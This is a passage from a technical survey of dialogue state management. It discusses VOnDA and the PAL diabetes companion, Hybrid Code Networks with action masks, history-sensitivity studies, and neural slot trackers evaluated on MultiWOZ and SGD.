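A module called the episodic memory lets PAL use its history in conversation. It searches past data for events worth mentioning, such as a finished task or an unusually disciplined week, and stores each as an episode with details such as the time, place and people involved. Each episode also has a trigger. If the trigger is the child's next log-in, the avatar can mention the event when it greets the child. Kaptein and colleagues wanted the avatar to show an interest in the child's daily life and encourage good habits.

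*Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* (Neerincx, van Vught et al., 2019) describes agreements, which are part of the ontology, about who can see the child's data. By default, the data go to PAL but not to parents or clinicians, and the child and the adults can agree on exceptions. A separate policy is to inform both parents and clinicians of signs of serious danger, including very high or low blood sugar. Lisa's 19.0 might therefore have reached her parents and her clinic before she corrected it.

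Developers using VOnDA can also specify in the ontology which kinds of fact should expire, and deletion rules in the database can then remove them. For example, remarks about a child's mood might be deleted after a month while glucose readings are kept. Kiefer and colleagues present this as an option and do not describe a working case. Any such rule would sacrifice some of the history for privacy, and a developer would have to decide whether to keep the robot's reasons for a warning after deleting the data that prompted it.

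### Rules propose, a statistical component chooses

VOnDA goes through its rules whenever the state changes, for instance when the child taps an answer or a timer runs out. A rule can immediately change the state or call other software. It can also make a proposal, a piece of code that VOnDA sets aside without running. One rule in the paper proposes that the system greet first if the user hasn't said hello within seven seconds. Another proposes returning the greeting if the user says hello.

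A change made by one rule may cause others to match, so VOnDA goes through the rules again, and keeps doing so until a pass produces no change and no new proposal. Only then does a statistical component pick one of the proposals. If $s^*$ is the state once the rules have settled and $P(s^*)$ the set of proposals, the action is

$$a = \underset{p \,\in\, P(s^*)}{\arg\max}\; \text{score}(p, s^*)$$

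People write the rules that produce $P$, but the score can come from a learned model, as it did in PAL. When the avatar could suggest any of three games, the component chose the one that its model of the child predicted would most increase either the child's knowledge or the child's happiness, which winning usually increases. The same component chose quiz topics that were neither too easy nor too hard.

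The learned part was also short of data. Kaptein and colleagues calculate that at 20 questions per topic, a child would have to answer more than 580 before the system had even a rough estimate for every topic. Their model therefore also uses earlier users' answers, and in their tests it reached accurate predictions about four times as fast, on average, as the comparison methods.

This arrangement lets a developer restrict the statistical component to games that a rule has proposed, just as the mask in the introduction prevents the network from taking a forbidden action. But the component uses a predictive model to choose among those games, so the developer cannot tell from the rules alone which one it will suggest to a particular child. If a warning about blood sugar must always be given, the developer can have a rule issue it directly or make sure that nothing competes with it.

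The repeated passes make the rules' effects harder to predict, as with OntoVPA. For example, two rules that kept undoing each other's changes would never reach a stable result. Kiefer and colleagues planned a tool to analyse how rules depend on each other, but had not built it by 2019.

### Seeing why a rule did not fire

VOnDA does have a debugger that shows what each rule is doing while the system runs. Suppose a developer has written this rule, in simplified notation:

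```
warn_high:
  if (reading.bloodSugar > 15 && !warnedToday)
     propose "Talk to your parents"
```

At 8:05 the log would show the rule's name, the time and the condition, with both halves coloured as true. After the correction at 12:30, the first half would be coloured as false and the second half would be grey, because the program doesn't check the second half of an "and" when the first is false. The developer can see at a glance that the lower reading, not the earlier warning, stopped the rule from giving a warning. With OntoVPA's graph, a developer could see which facts were present but would have to work out which of them had kept a rule from matching.

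Logging every rule would produce a lot of output, so developers choose which rules to log and whether to log them always, only when the condition is true, or only when it is false. This suits debugging better than auditing, because a rule that was not being logged at the time of an incident will have no log to check. The time-stamped facts may still be enough to reconstruct what happened.

The log also covers only the rules, so a developer would have to examine the statistical model to find out why the avatar suggested the quiz and not the memory game. Children using PAL can press a question mark to get an explanation. It might tell a child that the avatar is asking a question because it hopes the child will learn when to ask for help with diabetes. This explanation is faithful because it is based on the goal that the selection component is pursuing, but it leaves out why the component selected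 that goal over others.

As in OWL, missing values need care. VOnDA turns a test such as "blood sugar above 15" into two tests, whether a value exists and whether it is above 15. If Lisa types nothing, the condition is false and no warning follows. PAL partly compensates by tracking how regularly children fill in the diary and encouraging those who fall behind.

### Results with children

Kiefer and colleagues' evidence for VOnDA concerns its capacity. More than 40 people used the PAL system at once on a single virtual machine with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and the load stayed moderate. Kiefer and colleagues did not compare VOnDA with learned dialogue managers. They wrote that the designs differ so much that a comparison would have to judge the systems by their results in use, and that they could not yet provide one.

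PAL later produced results of that kind, though still without a learned system for comparison. Neerincx and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 49 Dutch and Italian children aged 7 to 14 either used PAL for three months or received their usual care. The PAL group gained more in knowledge about diabetes (p = 0.05), self-care (p = 0.01) and diabetes-related quality of life (p = 0.02). The researchers detected no effect on the children's glucose regulation or their parents' stress. They conclude that PAL improves "diabetes-control and well-being", but their data support the claim about well-being better than the claim about diabetes control.

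The trial tested the robot, games, personal goals and screens for adults together, so it cannot show how much the memory contributed or whether a different dialogue manager would have worked as well.

In an earlier round with 35 children, most stopped using the app within weeks because they found too little new in it and their interaction with the avatar was limited. The team then added games, videos and small talk. With the final version, 47 children logged in an average of 19 times each over two and a half to three months, with individual totals ranging from 1 to 55. The system was running more than 95 percent of the time.

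The final system had no speech recognition. Kaptein and colleagues found the freely available software too inaccurate, and sending children's voices to a cloud service raised privacy problems. PAL thus avoided most of the errors that can corrupt a readable record before any rule is applied to it, since a tapped quiz answer, for example, cannot be misheard. But we can infer little from its success about how well the same design would handle free speech.

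### Small talk

VOnDA represents what someone says as a type of dialogue act, a kind of situation and a flat list of details. An offer to carry a tool to a workbench becomes

```
Offer(Transporting, what=tool, to=workbench)
```

This is enough for most of the system's tasks, but Kiefer and colleagues found it inadequate for social talk, probably because a flat list can't easily represent one statement inside another. For example, if a child says "I was sad because Tom said I can't have cake at his party", the reason for the sadness contains another complete statement, what Tom said. Kiefer and colleagues expected that a small extension to the language would allow nested structures, since the underlying software could already handle them.

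PAL got around the problem by having the avatar lead the small talk, so the system doesn't need to understand a story about Tom's party in any depth. The avatar discloses something about itself, such as a habit or a meeting with another robot, and prompts the child to do the same. It reveals more personal things as its estimate of their "intimacy" rises. The estimate depends on measures such as how often the child responds properly to prompts. In a two-week test with 11 children, those who disclosed more also felt closer to the avatar.

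A team at Emory University tried to use explicit state for conversation on open topics, in a chatbot for the 2021 Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams. *An Approach to Inference-Driven Dialogue Management within a Social Chatbot* (Finch, Finch et al., 2021) treats a conversation as two speakers pooling information and drawing conclusions from it. The chatbot translates what the user says into logical predicates, infers new predicates by combining them with a larger store of knowledge, and turns a few of the results into an English reply.

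For example, a user might mention that her sister is visiting on Saturday. In a simplified, invented notation, the state could be:

```
sister(s, user)
visit(s, user)
time(visit, Saturday)
livesElsewhere(s)      (inferred)
```

The chatbot inferred the last line, which the user never said, from a rule that visitors usually live somewhere else. It can then sensibly ask where the sister lives. The team's adviser, Jinho Choi, expected users to have a very different experience than with chatbots built on state machines, according to Emory University (2021). A state machine can ask about the sister only if a developer has defined a path to that question.

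The drawback is that somebody has to supply the knowledge. A restaurant assistant needs to know about cities and cuisines, but a chatbot for any topic needs to know about sisters, visits and anything else a user might mention. Finch and colleagues built this content by hand. Their program reasons over a working memory of about 100 concepts, so it can draw on much less of the past than PAL can with its database. It can detect that two of its predicates contradict each other, but it can't resolve the conflict. PAL's rule for conflicting values also detects conflicts without resolving them, but with a glucose diary there is an obvious person to ask. In casual talk, a user who says they love dogs and later says they can't stand them may have been joking, or may have meant one particular dog.

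Finch and colleagues report problems with the implementation and give no user ratings of their own. The team's average ratings in the semifinals of the competition were among the top three, and it reached the final, as Clark (2021) reported in *Emory team makes finals in Amazon's Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence*. But users rated the chatbot as a whole, including its choice of topics and the wording of its replies. The team would have had to run the same chatbot with and without the logical state to find out how much it contributed.

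## Hybrid Code Networks: a recurrent network as dialogue manager

The developers of OntoVPA and VOnDA decided in advance what their systems would store about a conversation and how the systems would use that information. A Hybrid Code Network learns much of this from example conversations. Williams and colleagues kept ordinary code for tasks like looking up a name in a database and trained a recurrent network to choose the system's next action.

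In *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning*, Williams and Zweig (2016) had already argued that designing the state by hand is laborious and easy to get wrong. If a developer leaves out a detail, the policy may be unable to distinguish two situations that call for different actions. They built an assistant that places phone calls and trained it on 21 short conversations. A recurrent network could reproduce all 21, while a network without memory could not, because some turns had the same immediate input but different histories.

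### A state with no entry for "city"

Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give the traditional formula for updating a recurrent network's list of numbers, $h$:

$$h_t = g(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of features of the new message, and $h_{t-1}$ is the old state. $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights that the network learns in training, and $g$ maps each result into a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Each number in the new state therefore combines all the features and all the numbers in the old state.

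An invented network with only two numbers shows what this does to a fact like "the user has named a city". Suppose it has two features, one for a message that names a city and one for a message that names a cuisine, and that its state starts at zero. Let $g$ be the function tanh, and let the weights be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}0.2 & -0.6\\ -0.4 & -0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

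Four short conversations then leave the network in these states:

| What the user has named | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Only a city | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Only a cuisine | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| A cuisine, then a city | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| A city, then a cuisine | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Neither number represents "city". In the first three rows, the first number is larger than the second whenever the user has named a city, but the fourth row breaks this pattern. The network can still learn to act differently in each case because the four states differ.

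Real networks are harder to read. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that each word generally changed almost every number in the state, and that a single number could respond strongly to a whole set of words. However, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found individual cells that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Most units have no clear interpretation, according to *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). Researchers can sometimes recover a fact from the pattern across many numbers, but this takes special analysis, which a later section describes.

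Williams and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which is better at holding on to old information. The traditional update overwrites the whole state at every step. An LSTM also has memory cells, each of which keeps part of its old content and adds some new content:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

At each turn, the network recomputes the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$, both between 0 and 1. If $f_t$ stays at 0.95 for ten turns, about 60 percent of the original value remains. How long the system retains information thus depends on learned weights, whereas a developer using VOnDA can write an expiry rule.

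### Code before and after the network

In the restaurant system, the code that maintains the readable table finds names by matching the user's words against a known list. It then sends the network a signal that, for example, a location is now present. The network also receives a representation of the message's words and the system's previous action.

The network uses these to update its state and give a probability to each action template, a ready-made reply or database call with blanks for names. The version for real restaurant conversations had 58 templates. The code removes any forbidden actions, the system takes the most probable one that remains, and more code fills in the blanks. The network mainly has to learn when to ask, search or recommend.

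Williams and colleagues mention a bank as a case where programmed constraints are essential, since a customer must log in before seeing any account information. Suppose a similar system can also make payments, and the developer uses a mask to block them until the customer's identity is confirmed, just as the restaurant assistant could not recommend a place before it had a city. With $p(a)$ for the network's probability of action $a$ and $m(a)$ for the mask's 0 or 1, the rescaled probability is

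$$p'(a) = \frac{m(a)\,p(a)}{\sum_b m(b)\,p(b)}$$

A customer writes "Send 200 euros to Anna" without having confirmed who they are:

| Action | Network's probability | Mask | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the payment | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for proof of identity | 0.18 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Ask for the amount | 0.15 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Say goodbye | 0.05 | 1 | 0.13 |

The allowed actions have a total probability of 0.38, so the code divides each of their probabilities by 0.38. The system asks for proof of identity, although the network gave paying a much higher probability.

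The mask guarantees only that no payment happens while the code records the identity as unconfirmed. If the network had given 0.15 to asking for identity and 0.18 to asking for the amount, the system would have asked for an amount it already had. A developer could mask that question too, but the more actions the mask rules out, the closer the system comes to a hand-written policy. If a bug marks the wrong customer as confirmed, the mask will allow the payment.

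The division doesn't affect which action the system chooses if it always takes the most probable one. It matters during reinforcement learning, when the system tries out alternatives by picking actions at random according to their probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that a common form of masking is compatible with the standard way of learning from such trials.

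### How well it worked

Williams and colleagues first tested the design on two public sets of restaurant conversations. A program generated one set from rules, and its test included restaurant details absent from the training data. The other set came from people talking to real systems in the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge. A turn counts as correct only if the system's output exactly matches the recorded reply, and a conversation counts as correct only if every turn is correct.

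| System | Simulated: turns | Simulated: conversations | Real: turns | Real: conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 100% | 100% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Earlier network with the best turn accuracy | 96.0% | not reported | 51.1% | not reported |
| Hybrid network without mask | 100% | 100% | 55.6% | 1.3% |
| Hybrid network with mask | 100% | 100% | 52.7% | 1.5% |

The perfect scores on simulated conversations are not very impressive, since rules generated those conversations. The real conversations are more informative, and the rules did much worse than the networks on them.

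The score of 1.3 percent for whole conversations is low partly because the measure is strict. A system that independently got each turn right 55.6 percent of the time would complete a seven-turn conversation without error 1.6 percent of the time. A sensible reply also counts as wrong if the recorded system said something else, and the organisers of the challenge deliberately used different policies in the training and test conversations. The mask did not raise turn accuracy on this set. A developer would include it to rule out certain actions, and this test doesn't measure the harm those actions could do.

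The hand-written parts greatly reduced the training data needed. The hybrid network matched earlier networks with 200 training conversations instead of 1,618, but Williams and colleagues had to write about 250 lines of Python. The earlier networks had no such code, so the comparison measures the value of the whole combination and gives little evidence of whether this recurrent network learned better.

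The second test used a stronger set of rules. Microsoft's customer-support professionals had written a dialogue manager for real customers, and Williams and colleagues took conversations about forgotten passwords and inaccessible accounts. They went through each one and labelled the best available action at every turn, up to the first mistake. They then compared how far each system got before making an error:

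$$\Delta P = \frac{\text{conversations where the network lasted longer} - \text{conversations where the rules did}}{\text{all test conversations}}$$

The network, which used no mask or table of names, outperformed the rules after about 30 training conversations. Adding conversations generated from the rules improved it further. The evidence is decent, but the test set was small, with 148 conversations about passwords and 60 about accounts, averaging just over two system turns each. Williams and colleagues also chose the correct answers themselves, though they broke ties in favour of the rules.

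They also tried reinforcement learning with the phone-calling assistant. A successful conversation of $T$ system turns earned a return of $G = 0.95^{T-1}$, and a failed one earned nothing. Finishing in four turns was therefore worth 0.86, and finishing in eight was worth 0.70. After each conversation, the program adjusted the network's weights $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\Big(\sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t; w)\Big)(G-b)$$

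where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, $h_t$ here is the history of the conversation, and $b$ is an estimate of the average return. If a conversation went better than average, the update made its actions more likely, and if it went worse, less likely.

Learning was much faster when it started from as few as one to ten labelled conversations. In the 2016 version, some runs that started without any had not discovered certain sequences of actions after 10,000 conversations. All these conversations were with a simulated user. Its behaviour depended on about ten probabilities the researchers had set by hand, and real callers may well be less predictable.

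### Correcting the system with examples

This approach is attractive because someone who knows the job can improve the system without programming. They find a conversation that went wrong, choose the action the system should have taken and add the corrected conversation to the training set. Williams and Zweig could retrain their small network in under a second. The network's probabilities also helped them find mistakes. In one test, about 15 percent of all its choices were wrong, compared with 80 percent of the 20 choices with the lowest probabilities.

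Shukla, Liden and colleagues (2020), in *Conversation Learner*, turned this into a tool at Microsoft. It follows every path through a hand-drawn flowchart to generate training conversations, and converts the flowchart's conditions into masks. They compared the resulting network with the original rules on 3,000 customer-support conversations, and human judges rated the differences without knowing which system was which. At first the network did better in 4.5 percent and worse in 3.8 percent. After the researchers added three to five corrected examples, it did better in 13.8 percent and worse in 0.8 percent.

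That is a large improvement from a handful of corrections. Later corrections would probably help less, because Shukla and colleagues chose examples of common problems, such as users changing the subject or repeating themselves.

Correcting a Hybrid Code Network with a new training example can change its behaviour elsewhere, because the example changes weights that the network uses in every conversation. A new rule in OntoVPA acts only where its pattern matches, although it can compete with other rules there. Shalyminov and Lee (2018) give an example of such a correction in *Improving Robustness of Neural Dialog Systems in a Data-Efficient Way*. They inserted irrelevant requests into restaurant conversations, such as a question about frost in Durham. A Hybrid Code Network never gave the right response, which was to say that it hadn't understood. So they retrained the network with some user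 messages replaced by random words and labelled with the "didn't understand" response.

The network now handled 75.4 percent of the irrelevant requests correctly. Its accuracy on the original conversations also rose slightly, from 55.7 to 56.3 percent. But accuracy fell from 45.5 to 25.7 percent on turns in the modified conversations where users apologised before making a valid request ("So sorry man I want a moderately priced restaurant"). The overall score doesn't show this drop, since it rose from 43.8 to 57.5 percent. Another version of the network lost less than one percentage point on the apologetic requests, but handled only 53 percent of the irrelevant ones correctly.

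Developers can look for such side effects by replaying old conversations. Shukla and colleagues built a tool that shows the old and new systems' replies side by side. After every step of reinforcement learning, Williams and colleagues checked that the network still reproduced all its training conversations, and retrained it if it didn't. These checks can miss problems in conversations that nobody has collected.

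When a Hybrid Code Network asks an odd question, a developer can inspect the table, the mask and the probabilities, but the reason one allowed action scored higher than another is spread across the network's weights and state. Adding a corrected example may fix the problem without anyone finding the cause. VOnDA's mistakes are easier to trace because, if it fails to warn a child, its debugger can show which condition was false.

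### Do neural systems use the history they receive?

A dialogue system can receive the whole conversation and still use little of it. *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) tested this with LSTMs and small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on four sets of conversations. These models wrote their replies word by word and had no hand-written code around them. At test time, the researchers shuffled or reversed the order of the messages, deleted some of them, or scrambled the words within each one.

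They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the recorded reply. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. If scrambling the history barely raises the perplexity, the model made little use of the information that the scrambling destroyed.

In one everyday conversation, a customer asks for Chinese-style clothing and a shop assistant points out some handmade items. An LSTM replied "How much is it?" It gave the same reply after the researchers scrambled the words in every line, turning the opening one into "I afternoon help you Good?! Can". The table shows the average rise in perplexity for two of the four datasets. The LSTM here has an attention mechanism, which lets it look back at individual words.

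| | Everyday talk: LSTM | Everyday talk: transformer | Restaurant booking: LSTM | Restaurant booking: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with intact history | 29.65 | 28.73 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Rise when messages are shuffled | 2.54 | 0.82 | 41.21 | 0.38 |
| Rise when words are shuffled | 2.82 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Sankar and colleagues concluded that the models left much of the information available to them unused. The LSTM was an exception on restaurant conversations, where shuffling the messages had a large effect. This shows that the model was sensitive to message order, though part of the effect may simply reflect how little a scrambled booking resembles its training data.

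The conversations themselves may partly explain this. Mosig, Vlasov and Nichol (2020), in *Where is the context?*, trained several models to choose a system's next action in MultiWOZ, a large collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants and travel. One was an LSTM loosely based on the work of Williams and colleagues. Cutting the history from ten events to two barely changed the scores. Mosig and colleagues suspected that the paid volunteers who played the users wanted to finish quickly, so the last exchange was usually enough. *What Did You Say?* (2022) supports this with a count that doesn't depend on any model. Keeping track of what the user wanted required anything before the latest exchange in fewer than 4 percent of MultiWOZ turns.

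Training on such data does little to teach a model to use older messages. This partly explains why the models were insensitive to history, but not why scrambling the words of every message, including the latest, affected the transformers so little. Whatever the cause, access to a complete transcript is weak evidence of what a system remembers.

### What replaced recurrent managers

Transformers soon displaced recurrent networks in this role. In *Dialogue Transformers*, Vlasov, Mosig and Nichol (2019) argued that people often interleave topics, and that a transformer can select the relevant earlier turns, whereas a recurrent network tends to encode every turn in its state. *SOLOIST* (2020) used a single pre-trained language model for the whole task and adapted it to new jobs with a handful of corrected examples. Large language models then brought much larger training sets and many more parameters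 (*Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, 2025).

These newer models do use the conversation history, but it doesn't always help them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave four models shortened versions of real conversations. Deleting the entire history made replies much worse, but replacing the model's own earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often did no harm. In one case, a user asked for code using one method of simplifying data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its old answer that didn't belong in the new code, which caused a bug.

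Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a closer equivalent of the 2019 experiment on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a clear right or wrong answer, this turned 50.9 percent of failures into successes and 14.7 percent of successes into failures. Some of these reversals may be chance, because in a related test, repeating the same edit did not always have the same effect. Still, a developer who removes a model's old replies to prevent errors should expect to lose some correct answers too.

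Developers still put explicit structure around the learned part. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested customer-support agents on 703 conversations. The agents followed business rules much better when the design represented the procedure explicitly than when they worked from a fixed prompt. With that structure, the smaller GPT-4o-mini could outperform the more capable GPT-4o. A later section examines designs in which code also blocks an agent's actions, as the mask did in Hybrid Code Networks.

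## Neural state trackers: learned models that fill in a table of slots

A neural state tracker is a network that takes a conversation as input and outputs what the user wants as a table of slots and values. Other components use the table to query a database and choose a reply. In a Hybrid Code Network, hand-written code filled in the table, and the network kept a separate internal state that people couldn't read. With a neural state tracker, the network fills in the table, so people can read its interpretation of the conversation, and developers don't have to write a rule for every way of phrasing a request.

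In an example from *Scalable Neural Dialogue State Tracking* (2019), a user asks for a moderately priced restaurant in the west of town. The tracker should write:

```
price range   moderate
area          west
food          (empty)
```

The system finds three such restaurants. Because the food slot is empty, it asks whether the user prefers Indian, Italian or British food. The tracker then adds the answer to the table.

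### From a list of values to a description

Early trackers chose from closed lists of values. The organisers of the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge distributed a hand-designed restaurant ontology with the conversations, according to *Recurrent Neural Networks for Dialogue State Tracking* (2016). *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2016) reports that users could ask for 91 cuisines, 5 locations and 3 price ranges. A tracker could give each listed value a probability and pick the highest, but it then couldn't record a cuisine missing from the list.

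The fourth challenge made this harder by including many more slot-value pairs. *Robust Dialog State Tracking for Large Ontologies* (Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes the winning entry, which relied on elaborate string matching and on working out what words like "it" referred to. MultiWOZ followed in 2018, with 30 slots across several domains. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) divides the trackers built for the dataset into those that score every value in a predefined ontology and those that generate a value or copy it from the conversation. A tracker that copies can record a restaurant name that isn't in the ontology. According to *DarwinTOD* (2026), version 2.2 of the dataset built this distinction into the ontology by separating categorical slots from non-categorical ones.

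The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, or SGD, tests trackers on services they have never seen. About 77 percent of its 4,201 test conversations involve a service that is absent from the training data, according to Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *PyTOD*. The tracker receives a schema, which lists the service's slots with a short description of each. For a flight service, it might include:

```
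origin_city         flight departure city
destination_city    city in which the journey ends
ticket_fare_class   economy | business
```

*Candidate Attended Dialogue State Tracking Using BERT* (2026) points out that the description is the only information a tracker has about an unfamiliar slot. The ontology has thus changed from a list of permitted answers to a text that the network reads. A developer can add a service by describing it, without collecting new conversations.

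But the network may misread the description. Coca and colleagues' tracker put cities into a messaging service's location slot, which was meant for addresses, because "location" had always meant a city in its training data. In OntoVPA, a developer could have restricted the slot to addresses, and the software would have rejected a city.

Some neural trackers still use lists of values. In *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking*, Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) first select the slots that seem relevant to the conversation, then put only those slots and their candidate values into the prompt. They worry that including every slot and value would dilute the model's attention. Unlike OntoVPA, these trackers don't draw logical inferences from the ontology.

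### Thirty slots at once

Researchers usually score trackers by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot in the table is right. With $N$ turns, $K$ slots, predicted values $\hat v$ and correct values $v$,

$$\text{JGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat v_{t,k} = v_{t,k}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct slot and 0 for a wrong one, so a single mistake reduces the turn's score to zero. If a tracker got each of 30 slots right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all of them right in $0.99^{30} \approx 74$ percent of turns. At 98 percent per slot, the figure would be about 55 percent.

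A tracker's errors on different slots are not independent. In tests by Ye and colleagues, a tracker called STAR got 98.85 percent of individual slots right. Its joint score would have been 71 percent if its errors were independent, but it was 73.6 percent. Another tracker, SimpleTOD, got 96.97 percent of slots right. Its joint score was 57 percent, compared with the 40 percent expected from independent errors, so its mistakes must often have fallen in the same turns.

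Accuracy per slot makes trackers look better than they are, because most of the 30 slots are empty at any moment and a tracker that left every slot empty would get those right. Joint goal accuracy understates their performance, because it penalizes a misspelled cuisine as much as the wrong city and counts a mistake in the second turn again in every later turn until the tracker corrects it.

Joint goal accuracy can also overstate how well a tracker would work in a live system. Many trackers rewrite the whole table at every turn, so they can correct an earlier mistake. The recorded conversation continues unchanged after the mistake, but a live system would already have acted on the wrong value. Coca and colleagues therefore also calculated a stricter score, which counts a turn only if the table was right at every earlier turn of the same task. D3ST, which rewrites its table, fell from 76.5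 to 67.7 percent, while their own system, PyTOD, which writes only what has changed, fell from 82.2 to 78.4 percent.

### Errors in the answer key

The dataset labels used to train and test trackers can also be wrong. Version 2.1 of MultiWOZ changed 32 percent of the first version's state annotations because so many turns were mislabelled. Ye and colleagues then spent a month checking the validation and test conversations of version 2.1 and changed the labels in 41 percent of their turns. One user wanted a taxi to the museum of classical archaeology, but the label gave the museum of archaeology and anthropology. Another asked for a train after 10:00, but the label was 10:15. A third mentioned only a trip to Cambridge, but the label recorded that this user didn't care whether the hotel had internet.

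The corrections raised the scores of all eight trackers that they tested. These results from 2021 are now history, but they show how much the answer key matters:

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy, version 2.1 | Version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56.4% | 73.6% |
| TripPy | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| SimpleTOD | 51.8% | 57.2% |
| SOM-DST | 51.2% | 66.8% |

SOM-DST ranked last of these four trackers with the old labels and second with the new ones. Five computer science students who compared a sample of the labels preferred the new ones in about 20 percent of cases and the old ones in about 1 percent.

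Some labels have no single correct value. A user who writes that the hotel "does not need to have internet" may want a hotel without it or may not mind either way. SGD also has annotation errors. Coca and colleagues examined 173 of PyTOD's apparent mistakes, mostly on services where it did poorly, and attributed 26 percent to the annotation.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*GEM* (Zhu, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker that uses small trained networks to identify the slots the user has mentioned and a language model to fill in the values. The tracker reached a joint goal accuracy of 65.2 percent on MultiWOZ 2.2, compared with 63.8 percent for the best earlier tracker in the paper's comparison, from 2023.

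Language models without a trained tracker did much worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.4 percent with examples in the prompt and 32.5 percent without them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.3 percent without examples. In 2023, Hudeček and Dušek also found language models less accurate than specialised trackers, according to *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?*.

The gap is large, but it doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 can do, because both models tested are well behind them. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), smaller and older models lost accuracy sharply after two updates to a situation, while GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3 stayed more accurate, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. A trained tracker also learns the dataset's conventions, such as whether a user who says "hotel" has ruled out guest houses, while a general model has to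 infer them from a prompt.

Zhu and colleagues chose version 2.2 because they considered the later corrections irrelevant to their focus. That reason is hard to accept when measuring accuracy, since two older trackers scored 8 and 12 points higher on version 2.4 than on 2.2. GEM's table may well be correct more than 65 percent of the time.

The larger version of PyTOD scored 82.2 percent overall on SGD, 92.1 percent on services it had seen in training and 78.9 percent on new ones. A fine-tuned 2023 model about nine times its size scored 84.5 percent, although its developers used their own evaluation scripts.

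### Does the system act on the table?

An accurate table doesn't guarantee that the system will do the right thing. That depends on whether the component that chooses the action has access to information outside the table.

In PyTOD, it essentially cannot. Suppose a user has asked for flights from Mexico City, the system has asked for the date and destination, and the user replies, "Leaving the 7th of this month to San Diego." The network turns the reply into a line of code:

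```
x1.to_city = "San Diego"
```

The schema has no slot called to_city. The program detects this and gives a language model a multiple-choice question about which slot was meant, and the model picks destination_city. The program also detects that the system had asked for a date and received none, so it asks a model a second question, and the model finds the date in the conversation. Ordinary code then uses the completed table to determine what the system may do next.

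Coca and colleagues write that if the table is right, PyTOD is guaranteed to take an action its policy allows. AnyTOD, an earlier system they describe, also passes its written state to a fixed program, which recommends the next action. Such a record faithfully shows what the system acts on, but the system also acts on any errors in the record. With one car-hire service, PyTOD handled 90 percent of searches correctly but only 26 percent of reservations, largely because it failed to carry details over from the search to the reservation.

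The language-model bots in the introduction see the transcript as well as the table when they choose an action. This means they can overlook a correct table, but they can also recover from errors in the table by going back to what the user said.

Even a strong model may not benefit from seeing the state. In *SAGE*, Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to judge whether turns in booking conversations were acceptable. In one example, the user wants to book in Oxford, but the system fluently confirms Cambridge. Showing GPT-4.1 the table before and after each turn lowered its F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, by up to 0.09. Fixed checks and small language-understanding models, applied to the changes in the table, scored 0.87 on a mixed set of MultiWOZ errors, while the best GPT-4.1 judge scored 0.80. The comparison somewhat favours the checks, because Khoury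 and colleagues inserted the errors themselves and designed the checks to catch the same four types.

### An audit of writing the state down

*Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model decides better when it has to write down the state first. The state in this test is a single label for whether something the system remembers about a user still applies, which is much simpler than a table of slots.

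The model reads a task and four notes about the user, then chooses one of four policies: use the memory, ignore it, update it with newer information, or ask the user. For example, the notes might record that Jordan likes an aisle seat on flights and a window seat on trains. If the task is to choose Jordan's flight seat, the correct policy is to use the memory. Each of the 40 tasks has four versions of the notes, and each policy is correct for one version, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

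Each state corresponds to one policy. An "active" memory should be used, a "stale or irrelevant" one ignored and a "conflicting or superseded" one updated, while an "underspecified" one calls for a question. Chen and colleagues compared five prompts, all of which defined the four policies. They ran each prompt three times on all 160 examples:

| What the prompt asks for | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
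|---|---|---|
| The policy | 44.0% | 54.8% |
| The policy, after reading definitions of the states | 53.1% | 59.8% |
| The state, then the policy | 44.6% | 58.1% |
| The state, a reason, then the policy | 47.9% | 57.9% |
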